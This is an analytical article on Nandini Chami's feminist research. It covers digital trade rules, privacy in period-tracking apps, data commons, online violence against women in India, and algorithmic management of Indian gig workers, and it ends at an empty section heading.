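# Nandini Chami's feminist perspectives on data, AI and digital justice

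## Who is Nandini Chami, and what is the Feminist Digital Justice project?

Nandini Chami is a researcher and policy advocate in India who studies how digital technology affects women's work, income and rights. She is deputy director of IT for Change, a non-profit in Bengaluru that combines research and advocacy with field projects among women and girls. Her central claim is that most of the harm digital technology does to women arises because a few companies own the data, online platforms and AI systems through which a growing share of trade and work passes, though biased software and weak privacy also harm them.

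She has rarely made this case alone. Anita Gurumurthy, a founding member and the executive director of IT for Change, co-authored 15 of the 18 key publications listed in IT for Change's *Nandini Chami Curriculum Vitae* (2018). The two have kept writing together since, so it is hard to say which ideas began with whom.

Chami trained in community development at the Tata Institute of Social Sciences in Mumbai, and her early work stayed close to that field. From 2012 to 2014 she was on the core team of Women-gov, a project in India, Brazil and South Africa on whether digital networks could bring marginalised women into local government. According to IT for Change's *ITfC Leadership Team* page, her current job includes similar work, supporting the organisation's field centre, Prakriye, in training women's rights groups to use digital tools and in teaching adolescent girls in rural areas.

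The turn towards economics shows in *A feminist action framework on development and digital technologies*, a 2017 paper by Gurumurthy and Chami for the Association for Progressive Communications, an international network concerned with internet rights. The paper divided an old demand for a "right to communicate" into rights to access, to knowledge and to development. The gap between men's and women's internet use had grown from 11% to 12% worldwide between 2013 and 2016, and stood at 31% in the least developed countries. But Gurumurthy and Chami objected to the usual remedy, which was to bring women online as consumers and marginal workers and leave the rest to technology companies. They wrote that economic power lies with whoever manages the connections on a network and profits from the traces that users leave there, so women gain rather little from access on those terms.

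*Datafication* means turning people's activities, bodies and relationships into data that someone can store, analyse and sell. A woman who sells pickles from a stall knows which customers like them hot and which weeks are slow, and that knowledge is hers. If she moves to a shopping app, the company that runs it records every search, price, sale and return, and can compare her figures with those of thousands of other sellers, while she sees only her own. *Feminist political economy* is the study of how ownership, work and trade depend on and shape relations between the sexes, including unpaid work at home. Someone working in that tradition would ask who owns the sales records, who sets the commission and who minds the children while the seller makes her pickles. The *Global South* means the poorer and formerly colonised countries, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America.

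### The project and its papers

Feminist Digital Justice is a joint research and advocacy project of IT for Change and DAWN (Development Alternatives with Women for a New Era), a network of feminist scholars and activists from the Global South. Chami was its co-lead by 2018. The partners thought others were settling the political economy of data without feminists in the South. They wanted those feminists to take up the subject and connect it with older campaigns over women's work and rights. IT for Change's *Feminist Digital Justice* page lists seven issue papers, with Chami as a co-author of the first two.

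| No. | Date | Authors | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | October 2019 | Gurumurthy, Chami and Cecilia Alemany | Laws and data governance for a digital economy that works for Southern women |
| 2 | October 2019 | Gurumurthy and Chami | E-commerce, trade rules and women's empowerment |
| 3 | April 2020 | Gurumurthy | Work after the pandemic and the need for a new social contract |
| 4 | March 2021 | Vanita Nayak Mukherjee | Online education and social protection in Kerala, India |
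| 5 | April 2021 | Flora Partenio | Delivery workers and labour regulation in Argentina |
| 6 | December 2021 | IT for Change, with DAWN | The market in menstrual tracking apps |
| 7 | January 2022 | Kumudini Samuel, Partenio and Cai Yiping | Feminist digital activism, with cases from China and Argentina |

Gurumurthy, Chami and Alemany Billorou (2018) issued *Gender Equality in the Digital Economy*, a version of the first paper, in August of the year before that paper's listed date. They wanted new legal institutions and new ways of governing data to counter "data extractivism", in which companies take data from poorer countries and keep the profit. The project later produced the Declaration of Feminist Digital Justice, which DAWN's *Feminist Digital Justice (FDJ)* page describes as the work of 36 scholars and activists.

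Chami also works with other feminist networks. In 2019, she spoke at a workshop on trade and decent work held by WIDE+, a European feminist network. In *Nandini Chami*, her entry in the A+ Alliance's global directory of people working on feminist AI, she says she aims to bring feminist perspectives into policy debates on data governance and digital trade.

### The claim that e-commerce empowers women

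The project began its argument with trade, prompted by a declaration on trade and women's economic empowerment. Iceland, Sierra Leone and the International Trade Centre, a joint agency of the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the United Nations, launched the declaration at a WTO conference in Buenos Aires in December 2017. More than 120 governments signed it. The declaration was not binding, but it led to a series of seminars on how women could use the digital marketplace. In *Women’s empowerment and gender equality in the digital economy*, a set of slides for a United Nations meeting on e-commerce, Chami (2019) summed up the prevailing view that the digital revolution had brought women freedom as entrepreneurs, and that governments had only to simplify trade rules and open their markets. Her example was Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, who had said much the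 same at the WTO's 2018 public forum.

In the project's second issue paper, *From ill-founded delusions to real possibilities*, Gurumurthy and Chami (2019) called the declaration "technically progressive but blatantly tokenistic". They suspected that its sponsors were using women's empowerment to keep e-commerce on the WTO's agenda after India and the African Union had blocked formal talks. Chami made the argument in her own name in a June 2019 article for Bot Populi, an online magazine that covers digital issues from a Global South perspective.

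The word "automatically" is perhaps unfair to the other side's view. Gurumurthy and Chami themselves report that the World Bank's representative at the 2018 forum spoke of unequal care duties, unequal control of property and restrictive social norms. They concede that everyone agrees on the obstacles but disagrees about the remedy. The trade institutions proposed training, finance, mentoring and internet access for women's businesses. Gurumurthy and Chami wanted governments to regulate the platforms and feared that trade agreements would take away the power to do so.

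### From a trade rule to a market stall

The two authors worry about binding rules in particular, and about countries signing them before they have a digital policy of their own, because a government cannot repeal a treaty clause by itself as it can a statute that turns out badly. If it breaks the clause, its trading partners may bring a complaint and withdraw benefits. IT for Change's *Why the Dominant Digital Trade Paradigm Will Not Work for Women* traces the likely effects of several clauses that richer countries were promoting.

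One clause bans customs duties on electronic transmissions. Another common demand is for a higher *de minimis* threshold, the value below which an imported parcel pays no duty. Both measures would reduce most developing countries' revenue, because these countries buy more across borders online than they sell. They also depend on tariffs more than rich countries do because they collect little tax from companies. According to this argument, a government with less money spends less on clinics, childcare and social security. Women then provide the missing care unpaid, and a trader nursing a parent has less time for her stall.

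The size of this effect is uncertain. A duty on electronic transmissions would fall on products such as software and films, while the goods that compete with a market trader's mostly arrive in parcels, which the ban does not cover. Jose and Kaukab (2025) report in *Electronic Commerce and the World Trade Organization* that opponents of the ban answer that electronic transmissions have no clear legal definition, so the exemption could spread to designs for 3D printing and anything else that becomes digital. Supporters say governments can raise the money through value-added tax instead, but opponents reply that many poorer states lack the administration to collect it. Even if revenue falls, IT for Change is too quick to say that welfare cuts will follow "directly", since a government can also borrow or tax something else.

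Amazon shows one default seller for each product in a position called the Buy Box. According to a figure Gurumurthy and Chami cite, 82% of Amazon's sales pass through it. Amazon does not publish the formula for choosing the seller, but low prices, free shipping, few defects, quick replies and plentiful stock seem to help. Most women-led firms in developing countries are small, with thin margins and little money to hold stock, so they are at a disadvantage. A regulator who suspected unfair ranking would need to see the code, but a treaty that forbids governments to demand source code could prevent that. The reasoning is sound, but it is inferred from the criteria. Neither author offers figures on how often women and men win the position, and a small firm run by a man would face the same difficulty. IT for Change cites more direct evidence about workers, from research which found that platforms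 for domestic work in the Global South matched workers with households by marital status, religion and caste.

Data flows come next. IT for Change wants governments to build public online marketplaces that favour women producers, and to support them with a data commons, meaning pooled data governed as a shared social resource with no absolute owner. The state would need data that private platforms hold. If it has promised to let data leave the country freely, it cannot insist that companies keep a copy at home, and it has lost a means of getting at the data. (A copy on a local server does not by itself give anyone the right to read it, so a government would need a law on access as well.)

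Market-access clauses would restrict the conditions that a country can put on a foreign platform. One condition Chami suggests in the Bot Populi article is that a company must buy a set share of its goods from women's producer organisations to receive a licence. She and Gurumurthy worried most about farming. Proposals for the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, a trade agreement then being negotiated by 16 Asian and Pacific states, included ending local sourcing requirements for agriculture. According to the issue paper, the region has 420 million family farms, which are mostly worked by women and grow over 80% of its food. The paper also includes an account by Kartini Samon of GRAIN, which supports small farmers, of how Alibaba began by connecting Chinese farmers with city customers and then moved into food retail and farm ownership.

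At a public consultation in December 2018, a street vendor from Bengaluru described her fear: "Amazon is like the Guppy fish in the pond." She explained that Amazon could sell at a loss until the other traders had gone, while she needed a small profit every evening. Leaving the platforms is not much of a solution for those already on them. Women who run homestays in Indonesia told researchers they could get few guests on their own or many through TripAdvisor, which could announce discounts without warning them.

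The 2019 issue paper cites a survey of 2,200 small firms in 11 developing countries, which found that platform commissions reached 40% "in some cases". Later versions of the claim are stronger. Chami's article puts the commissions of dominant platforms at "nearly 40%", and a later paper puts them at "over 40 per cent". The survey supports the complaint about fees, which the firms named among their biggest problems, but it does not show that 40% is a typical commission.

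The argument also has a gap between what benefits a country and what benefits the women in it. Gurumurthy and Chami quote Sengupta of the Third World Network, a Southern advocacy group, as saying that a trade policy can serve a woman in Nepal only if it first serves Nepal. That may be necessary, but it is plainly not sufficient, because a government that keeps its right to regulate may use it to help a well-connected domestic company. In *Building Back Better with E-Commerce*, Gurumurthy and Chami (2021) partly address this by saying that states must share the value of data among all citizens and restrain domestic giants as well as foreign ones. They leave the question of what would make a state do this to politics.

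### The case for online markets

The best evidence against them is in that same 2021 paper. Women own 75% of the African firms that trade only through e-commerce and more than half of the shops on Alibaba, and they make up 55% of Airbnb's hosts. Worldwide they own or manage only about a third of small and medium-sized firms, so online markets do seem easier for women to enter. Gurumurthy and Chami answer that these women probably come from better-off families, and that women-led firms on Alibaba earn 18% less in sales than firms led by men. The first reply is a guess, and they word it as one. The second shows that women do worse than men online, but to show that women do worse online than they would have offline, one would also need the gap between men's and women's sales in ordinary shops.

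International agencies still see more gain than loss. The World Bank describes women who join the digital economy for income, often in formal work, and gain skills and access to services such as mobile money. The UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA, 2025) likewise finds that women in developing countries benefit from platforms and e-commerce, but that lack of internet access and informal work keep many of them out. It recommends cheaper internet, training and support for women entrepreneurs. The International Trade Centre's *E-commerce Negotiations at the WTO* (2023) takes a position between the two camps, proposing to keep the trade rules but write gender equality into them.

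Supporters of a treaty also cite large numbers. In March 2026, 66 WTO members agreed to bring an E-Commerce Agreement into force among themselves. In the joint announcement, DFAT's *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements* (2026), Australia, Japan and Singapore cite research by the WTO and the OECD, a body of mostly rich countries. The researchers estimate that if every WTO member applied the agreement, world output would rise by $8.7 trillion by 2040, with the largest benefits in low- and lower-middle-income economies. The announcement gives no estimate for women, and street vendors can lose even when the economy as a whole gains.

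The agreement is also milder than the one Chami and Gurumurthy feared in 2019. It bans duties on electronic transmissions, with a possible review after five years, and requires members to have laws protecting personal data. The official factsheet lists no rule on source code or the free flow of data across borders, although the parties may return to subjects they left out. So the tariff argument applies directly to this treaty, while the arguments about algorithms and data apply, for now, to other agreements or later rounds of negotiation.

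The agreement also doesn't bind countries that stay outside it. It needs 45 ratifications, which its sponsors hope to have by mid-2027, according to the WTO's *Members discuss preparations to bring E-Commerce Agreement into force by mid-2027*. India and Pakistan have challenged the use of WTO staff and procedures for a pact that the full membership never approved, and Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports that the United States and Brazil also raised doubts in July. The WTO-wide promise not to impose duties on electronic transmissions, which members had renewed at every ministerial conference since 1998, is "currently lapsed", according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*. A poorer country may still give up such duties in a bilateral deal. Jose and Kaukab note that the United States has been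 putting a permanent and unconditional ban into its deals with individual partners, including Cambodia and Malaysia.

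## How does data collection harm women, and why is privacy not enough?

A period-tracking app asks for the dates of a woman's periods and predicts the next one. Many apps also ask about sex, contraception, mood, pain and medicines, most of which they don't need for the prediction. In *Data Subjects in the Femtech Matrix*, Chami, Bharati and colleagues (2021) examined what companies allow themselves to do with the answers. "Femtech" is the industry's word for technology aimed at women's health. Chami conceived the study with Gurumurthy and was its lead author.

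The team used download figures and advice from activists in Asia, Africa and Latin America to choose four apps with many users in the Global South. A German company runs Clue, American companies run Flo and MyFLO, and a firm registered in the British Virgin Islands runs Period Tracker. The researchers read each privacy policy to find out what data the company collected, who it shared the data with and which country's law applied. They also interviewed nine feminist digital rights activists and two developers of non-commercial trackers, for about an hour each.

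They found that consent was all or nothing. Users had to agree at the start to open-ended lists of data, with phrases such as "may include". Under MyFLO's policy, the "only recourse" for a user who disliked its data sharing was not to use the app. Flo's policy treated data as no longer personal once the company had removed names and other identifiers, and allowed the company to share that data with partners. Flo had announced collaborations with the drug companies Bayer and Myovant Sciences. Clue did better, naming the outside firms that received data and giving users an email address for opting out of research, but it did not explain how it chose the researchers, nearly all of whom were in the United States and the European Union.

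A privacy policy lists what a company reserves the right to do, so this method cannot show how often data was shared. For evidence of sharing, Chami and colleagues relied on other sources, including the US Federal Trade Commission, which had accused Flo of sharing health information with advertisers despite its own promises. They also cite *How private is your period?* (Shipp and Blasco, 2020), which reviewed 30 Android trackers and found that none gave users all the information about their rights that European law requires.

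The claim about design is plausible but has less evidence behind it. Chami and colleagues write that the apps assume a user who is female, heterosexual and monogamous and who mainly wants to manage her fertility. On such an app, a lesbian who tracks her periods because of migraines would get forecasts of her fertile days. They draw this point from earlier research and from an interview with Catherine D'Ignazio of MIT, who complained of "pink and roses" and thought that American ideas of gender would fit other societies even worse. They did not check the four apps' screens for these assumptions, so the study adds little evidence of its own.

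The authors also say that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people only within Europe, so a woman elsewhere gains nothing by choosing a German app. This misreads the law, which binds a company established in the EU wherever its users live. Their point about enforcement is stronger. Jelen Paclarin of the Women's Legal and Human Rights Bureau asked them who would bring the case for a user in Southeast Asia if the app's owner insisted on an American or European court.

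### Period trackers since Dobbs

In June 2022 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* that the constitution gives no right to abortion, which left states free to ban it. A record of a missed period could now become evidence. In *Beyond Data Bodies*, an essay to which Chami and Gurumurthy's work also contributed, Tiwari, Bali and colleagues warn that police could get such records from apps or data brokers. They give two examples, neither involving a period tracker: US agencies had bought location data without warrants, and police in Nebraska had used Facebook messages to investigate a mother who helped her teenage daughter end a pregnancy. They blame the Nebraska case on *Dobbs*, but the abortion came before the ruling, and the state already banned abortions after 20 weeks.

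Flo responded in September 2022 with an "Anonymous Mode", which, according to SFLC.in's *Menstruapps*, lets people use the app without giving a name or email address. This makes it harder to trace a diary to its owner, but the company can still learn from everyone's diaries combined.

Users sued Flo, Google, Meta and the analytics firm Flurry over software development kits, blocks of ready-made code that developers build into their apps. They alleged that Meta had used its kit to record their answers to questions about their last period and their pregnancy goals. Labaton Keller Sucharow, one of the users' law firms, says on its page *Frasco v. Flo Health Inc* that the class covers people who entered such information in the United States between November 2016 and February 2019. Google and Flurry settled before the trial, and Flo settled during it. On August 1, 2025, the jury found Meta liable.

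The jury applied a 1960s California wiretapping law that carries a penalty of $5,000 per violation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta's Health Privacy Trial Loss Spotlights Power of Wiretapping*. MLex's *Jury's privacy verdict against Meta over health app data upheld* (2025) reports that the judge refused to overturn the verdict. The users' lawyer estimated that there could be 1.6 million claimants, according to Bloomberg Law's *Flo Privacy Suit May Cost Meta Billions as Judge Backs Users* (2025). At one violation each, the penalties would total $8 billion. The other three companies settled for a total of $59.5 million, and the judge said in October 2026 that he would approve the settlements, according to Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal*.

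So privacy law has more force than the 2021 study suggests. But the violation was listening in without consent, which a company avoids by obtaining valid consent. The class also excludes people who used Flo outside the United States, and the claims concerned intercepted answers, not the anonymised data that Flo reserved the right to share with partners.

### From data bodies to a data commons

Many feminists have responded to such apps by arguing that data about a woman's body, which they call her "data body", is in effect part of her body and deserves the same protection. The comparison has some force, because an employer who knows that a worker is trying to conceive has power over her whether he learned it from a doctor or a database. Chami and colleagues cite press reports that employers and health insurers used Ovia, a pregnancy app, to monitor workers. The usual remedies are stricter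 consent and apps that keep all data on the user's phone, such as drip, Periodical and UNICEF's Oky.

Gurumurthy and Chami (2022), in *Beyond data bodies*, accept this view and want those protections, but consider them insufficient. Even if a woman controls her own data, companies can draw conclusions about her from other people's. The 2021 study quoted a group of economists who warned about Google's purchase of Fitbit, a maker of fitness trackers. They said Google could link health to other behaviour among some Fitbit users, then predict the health of billions of people who had never owned a Fitbit.

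In a hypothetical example, 100,000 women share their period diaries and shopping records with a company, and 2,000 of them are in early pregnancy. Of those 2,000, 60% (1,200) start buying folic acid and ginger tea, as do 3% (2,940) of the other women. Asha has never used a tracker, but her pharmacy's loyalty card shows that she has bought both products. The company can now estimate her chance of being pregnant at 1,200 in 4,140, or 29%, instead of 2%.

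But the guess needs Asha's purchases as well as the pattern. She cannot withdraw the pattern, but a strict privacy law could stop the pharmacy from sharing her purchase data. Gurumurthy and Chami answer that data collection is spreading from websites into household devices and every part of the economy, so people could not escape it even by giving up online platforms. Their argument is about how hard it is to withhold data, and it does not show that better privacy law would fail.

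Gurumurthy and Chami's second argument would hold even if no company ever learned anything about Asha. Whoever owns the pooled data decides what to study with it. Private investors are unlikely to fund knowledge that mainly helps poor women, so a company may study who will pay for fertility treatment and neglect anaemia. Their example is Facebook's Covid-19 survey, which covered more than 67 countries. Facebook published the overall findings, but researchers who wanted the detailed data needed joint approval from Facebook and MIT.

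*Data sovereignty* is the authority of a person, community or country to decide how data about them is used. Gurumurthy and Chami observe that policy debates usually cover only the individual, who consents, and the state, which controls what crosses its borders. They want to add a community's right to decide democratically what its data is used for. To do this, they propose a health data commons, in which access to pooled, anonymised data would depend on whether the applicant wanted it for commercial, non-commercial or public-sector purposes. Cooperatives could run such pools, as could data trusts, which hold data on other people's behalf.

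### One user and a public health pool

Now suppose Asha does use a tracker, from the public health service. *The High Stakes of Tracking Menstruation* recommends such apps from bodies like Britain's National Health Service. Her diary stays on her phone. She bleeds heavily for eight days a month, and she agrees to send that fact, with her age and district but not her name, to a pool that a data trust manages. Gurumurthy and Chami set out the principle of conditional access but not specific rules, so the conditions below are only one way to apply it.

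| Applicant | Purpose | Possible condition |
|---|---|---|
| District health office | Deciding where to open anaemia clinics | Free access to totals for each district |
| University researcher | Studying the causes of heavy bleeding | Supervised access, with a duty to publish |
| Drug company | Developing a treatment | A fee, and a low price for public clinics |
| Advertiser | Finding women who may be pregnant | Refusal |

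Asha may get a clinic nearby, and so may a neighbour who sends no data. The drug company has to bargain with a body that represents patients instead of making a private deal with an app, as it can now. But only women with smartphones and some trust in the health service will contribute, so relying on the totals may put clinics in the wrong districts.

The refusal in the last row is what protects Asha from the guess about her pregnancy. A law against using intimate data to profile people for marketing would also protect her, without a commons, and Chami and colleagues had already proposed banning such business models in 2021. The commons addresses the second argument, about who gains from the knowledge. Gurumurthy and Chami present collective control as the solution to both problems, but the fact that a woman cannot really opt out is a better argument for the ban than for the commons.

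### The dispute with other feminists

Gurumurthy and Chami place Anja Kovacs, of India's Internet Democracy Project, among the writers who link control over the data body to control over the living body. They also quote with approval her view that neither bodies nor data "exist outside of the social world". They therefore disagree with Kovacs less than a contrast between individual and collective rights would suggest, and mostly about the remedy.

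Kovacs's approach is safer in one respect. Few people would let a woman's neighbours vote on whether a doctor examines her, but a community that controls a data pool could well vote to use her records. Gurumurthy and Chami avoid this by keeping "inviolable personal autonomy" over how much each person shares. They therefore need the comparison with the body to limit their own proposal.

In their book *Data Feminism*, D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein ask data scientists to value many kinds of knowledge, including what people know as "living, feeling bodies". Gurumurthy and Chami reply that a company can record more identities and feelings without giving up any power. An app could add settings for trans and lesbian users and then sell their data too. Gurumurthy and Chami give the example of Singles' Day, the Chinese shopping festival that Alibaba made famous, which upset the conventions of Valentine's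 Day but also made single people easier to sell to.

The reply is a sound criticism of companies that treat diversity as a product feature, but it is less fair to the book, which also has chapters on challenging power and on the hidden labour behind data. In an interview for the 2021 study, D'Ignazio told Chami's research team that "data extractivism" perpetuates colonial inequalities, which is close to what Gurumurthy and Chami say.

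### Objections to collective control

Someone has to represent the community in decisions about its data. If the men who run a village cooperative also run its data pool, they might learn how many women there use contraception, and in a small village it would not be hard to guess which ones. Gurumurthy and Chami recognize this risk and call for rules against "elite capture" and "local patriarchies". They do not say who would write those rules, or whether women would have a majority on the board or a veto.

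The state is a harder problem. Tiwari and colleagues argue, in light of Dobbs, that American campaigners defended abortion too narrowly, as a matter of privacy, and lost sight of the healthcare and childcare women need to have a real choice. They conclude that data, too, should serve "reproductive justice". But a public pool of menstrual data could expose women to prosecution in a state that prosecutes abortion. Removing names is not enough because, as the essay itself explains, anonymous location data can show which clinics receive many patients from other states. A statute could bar the police from the pool, but a later legislature could repeal it. Data that stays on a phone is safer because the police can't request it from a central database, although they may still seize the phone.

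The 2021 study acknowledges that authoritarian governments use data laws against their people, but argues that this criticism draws attention away from the weak position of Southern states against foreign companies. Both points can be true, but the second doesn't reduce the danger to a woman threatened by her own government.

One may also doubt that sovereignty can be a feminist idea. The word traditionally means supreme authority over a territory, and states have used that authority to control when women have children. Applied to one person, it suggests an owner who owes nothing to anyone, which Gurumurthy and Chami reject as "possessive individualism". They redefine it as the forming of a common will among people who depend on one another. This definition is coherent, but "democratic control" would describe the same thing equally well. The older meaning also returns in the 2021 study's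 call for recognition of the "jurisdictional sovereignty of nations and peoples" over data, since only a state can enforce that against a foreign company.

### Online violence and the law of modesty

Chami's work on online abuse began before the work on apps and relies much more on privacy. IT for Change's *Technology-mediated Violence against Women in India* (2017, revised January 2018) reviewed the offences a woman could invoke. IT for Change credits Gurumurthy as research lead, Chami as research associate and Amrita Vasudevan as research assistant.

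They found that Indian law mostly treated abuse as an offence against decency or a woman's "modesty". If a man posts a nude photograph that his former girlfriend sent him in confidence, the obscenity sections punish him for publishing a sexual picture, and she would have committed the same crime by posting it herself. A 2013 voyeurism clause, however, is based on consent and covers pictures that a woman allowed someone to take but not to share. If the man instead posts her address and telephone number, without threatening or slandering her, neither the obscenity sections nor the voyeurism clause helps her.

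IT for Change proposed replacing the offence in section 509 of the penal code, insulting a woman's modesty, with a "criminal breach of privacy" that would include circulating her personal information without consent. The proposal is close to the data-body view that Gurumurthy and Chami later called insufficient. That view works better here, because one person usually harms another directly and the victim can say what she did not agree to.

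The 2017 paper weighed such amendments against a separate law on online violence. Sceptics of a new law said that India's problem was enforcement and that earlier special statutes had not brought justice to the most oppressed. Supporters replied that amendments would take too long and miss what is distinctive about online abuse. IT for Change's *Examining technology-mediated violence against women in India* favours a new law. India has since replaced its penal code. *Reimagining Legal Approaches to Technology-Facilitated Violence Against Women in India* finds that the new code still relies on modesty and neglects psychological harm and the privacy of information.

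### What young women in South India reported

For *Born digital, Born free?*, Gurumurthy, Vasudevan and Chami (2019) surveyed 881 college women aged 19 to 23 in Karnataka, Kerala and Tamil Nadu, and held 14 focus groups and 44 interviews. The women filled in the questionnaire themselves in late 2018, according to IT for Change's *How the online space for women is in a crisis*.

Of the 881 women, 326 (37%) had experienced harassment, abuse or unwanted behaviour online. The figure in the heading "Over 80% have faced online sexual harassment", from IT for Change's summary of the study, must refer to these 326 women, which makes it about 30% of the whole sample. The percentages below also refer to the 326.

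| Experience or response | Share of the 326 women |
|---|---|
| Harassment on more than one occasion | 90% |
| Stalking, or repeated demands for a sexual relationship | 44% |
| Leaked personal information or fake profiles | 39% |
| Less use of devices, and deleted social media accounts | nearly 40% |
| Complaint to college authorities | 13% |
| Request for help from the police | 10% |

The sample covers students in three states, so it cannot give a rate for young Indian women in general. Its best evidence is on why women stay silent, which matters because a new offence would do little for women who never report what happened to them. More than half of the 326 had not asked parents or relatives for help, and nearly half of those feared that the family would take away their phone or laptop. Many also expected insensitive treatment from the police, who preferred to use the obscenity sections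 even where a law based on consent was available.

Some women in Tamil Nadu had to use a brother's phone to go online, and some in Kerala had to give male relatives their passwords. Their families could still read the records in a period tracker that stored everything on the device to keep it from the company.

The authors also blame platforms, because companies design them to spread whatever attracts clicks. This fits Chami's broader argument about ownership, but the survey did not compare platforms with different designs or owners. The survey more directly supports the criticism of families, colleges and the police.

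### AI-made sexual images

Women in the 2018 research described threats to release their photograph "morphed" with a pornographic one. AI tools have since made such pictures quick to produce from an ordinary portrait, so a woman can become a target without ever having shared an intimate image. A law about betrayed confidence does not quite fit this case, because she may not have shared the portrait in confidence. The consent that matters here is her consent to the use of her likeness.

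India amended its rules for online platforms in February 2026. Platforms now have two hours to remove intimate images posted without consent, as Aryan reports in *Govt toughens rules on AI content, mandates 3-hour takedown timeline*. This limit, down from 24 hours, covers morphed pictures and deepfake pornography, according to Mondaq's *MeitY notifies the IT Amendment Rules 2026*. Platforms have three hours, down from 36, to remove other unlawful material after a court or government order. In August, a minister defended the changes in parliament and added that platforms must label lawful AI-made content, according to IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026).

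Companies that offer AI image tools must also use technical measures to stop people from making unlawful pictures, as Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3‑hour takedown for illegal content* explains. This goes further than the 2019 study, which asked for prompt responses to complaints, a legal duty of care and an independent regulator with power to penalise companies and their managers. The rules prohibit "obscene" images as well as intimate images made without consent, so they keep the mixture of consent and decency that IT for Change criticised in 2017.

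The short deadlines could lead to excessive censorship, a risk the 2019 study had raised about earlier proposals. Singh (2026), in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*, expects platforms to rely more on automated systems and to remove satire and political comment along with the fakes. The risk seems smaller for the two-hour rule, because a platform can often recognise a nude image without judging its politics. That rule may also help some of the women who told no one in 2018, since a woman can complain to a platform without involving a parent or the police. It does not help a woman who does not know the picture exists, or whose picture is circulating in a private WhatsApp group.

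## What do platform algorithms do to women's work?

A labour platform is a company whose app matches workers with customers and sets the terms of the job, as Uber does for drivers and Urban Company does for beauticians and cleaners. Like a period-tracking app, it collects intimate details about people's days, but it also uses the data to manage their work. *Algorithmic management* is the use of software to assign, time and rate work, and to pay and discipline workers. Chami co-wrote two field studies of how Indian workers experience it.

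### Time, family and unpaid help

For *The Unbearable Lightness Of Being A Gig Worker* (2025), Ganapathy, Chami and Agarwal interviewed 11 women and eight men in Kochi, Kolkata, Mumbai and New Delhi between March and May 2023. The workers delivered food, drove, gave beauty treatments or did home repairs. Sixteen of the 19 worked full-time, for about eight hours a day on average, and ten were their household's main earner, although companies often present such work as a flexible way to earn something extra.

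The study starts from *social reproduction*, the mostly unpaid work of feeding, raising and caring for people that makes paid work possible. A driver can start work at seven because somebody cooked his breakfast and will be home when the children return from school. Ordinary employers cover part of that cost through sick pay, maternity leave or a pension. According to Ganapathy and colleagues, platforms leave all of it to the worker and her family, and profit in three ways.

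They argue that all of a worker's time becomes available to the platform. Nancy left a job in customer care for the flexible hours of food delivery. She chooses when to log in and takes a break at three to fetch her daughter from a childcare centre, but if a restaurant is slow with an order just before then, she arrives late.

"All" is too strong, though. Padma gained real flexibility when she gave up nursing for food delivery, although she said the hospital job was much better. She left because she could not keep taking days off when her children were ill, and now she can stop when she has to. She and her husband, who also delivers food, think of themselves as working 365 days a year, but they take off birthdays and the main festivals.

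The next claim is that the whole household reorganises itself around the app. Sapna, a single mother, gives beauty treatments for Urban Company. She gets her daughter ready for school, and her own mother looks after the girl in the afternoon. Urban Company pays Sapna for her hours but also benefits from her mother's unpaid childcare. Men's households adapt differently. Madhavan delivers food part-time to "pass time", while his wife, who has a well-paid full-time job, does all the cooking. But the app can hardly have caused that arrangement, and the study doesn't compare these households with those of nurses or shop assistants, where grandmothers also look after children.

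Ganapathy and colleagues argue that platforms profit from unpaid help and from social hierarchy. Alka, a food delivery worker, says the app usually shows the wrong location, so she phones the customer for directions, which saves the company failed deliveries. Sometimes she also buys medicine on the way as a favour. The argument about hierarchy is weaker. Guards turn riders away from the front doors of a shopping mall, and customers tell them to leave food on the doorstep. The researchers connect this with caste rules about purity, though some of those customers may only have kept a habit from the pandemic. Workers tend to blame such insults on one rude person, which the researchers think stops them from uniting against the company. That may be so, but the study doesn't show how the insults raise anyone's profit or how much the unpaid work is worth.

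### Three seconds a scan

For *There's no ghost in the machine!* (2025), Sanjay, Chami and colleagues interviewed 26 workers and five union organisers, mostly between November 2024 and February 2025. Half of the workers were at an Amazon warehouse in Manesar, near Delhi. The others worked for platforms such as Swiggy, Zomato and Urban Company, nearly all in Bengaluru. The title is a warning against treating an algorithm as a boss with a mind of its own, because people choose the targets and penalties and managers can then blame the software.

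In a focus group, Amazon warehouse workers in Manesar said they had to scan 1,200 products an hour, or one every three seconds, while also loading them into a truck. If a worker spends five minutes in the toilet, she falls 100 scans behind. Amazon's tracking system, ADAPT, records idle time. One worker said it used to take nine bad reports to get someone dismissed and barred from every Amazon warehouse, but managers now issue formal warnings without waiting for the reports to add up. The workers earn between 14,000 and 18,000 rupees a month.

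A larger survey supports the complaint about pressure, though not the exact number. UNI Global Union and an Indian association of Amazon workers surveyed 1,838 people in 2024, and four in five warehouse workers called their targets difficult or very difficult. Unions ran the survey, so it probably reached more unhappy workers than contented ones.

Urban Company applies its targets through auto-acceptance, a feature it introduced in 2023. When a worker switches it on, the software books jobs for her and she can't turn them down. The company says the feature is meant to reduce the time workers spend looking for jobs. Workers may earn more with it on, but they can't easily switch it off that day. They can cancel a job without a penalty only if they have an accident or, for a single day, if they are ill and have a doctor's note.

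In an example with invented figures, two beauticians are both free from 9:00 to 3:00, 25 days a month, and keep 400 rupees from each job. One turns on auto-acceptance and gets four jobs a day. The other has to be at the school gate at 3:30 and can't risk a booking at 2:45, so she picks her jobs by hand and finds three a day. She earns 10,000 rupees (25%) less a month, although both women are available for the same hours.

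The study's evidence for this effect on mothers comes from a male union organiser, because all five of its urban services workers were men. In *New Digital Terrains, New Struggles*, Anousha and Bhargav interviewed Saranya, a Bengaluru beautician and union leader who has spent five years with Urban Company. She said she had to accept automatic bookings, reach each job within 15 minutes and mark herself available for 13 hours every weekend. Her account is harsher than that of the organiser, who described a choice. The terms may differ between services or have changed over time, but either version is hard to combine with caring for a small child.

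### Ratings, tracking and appeals

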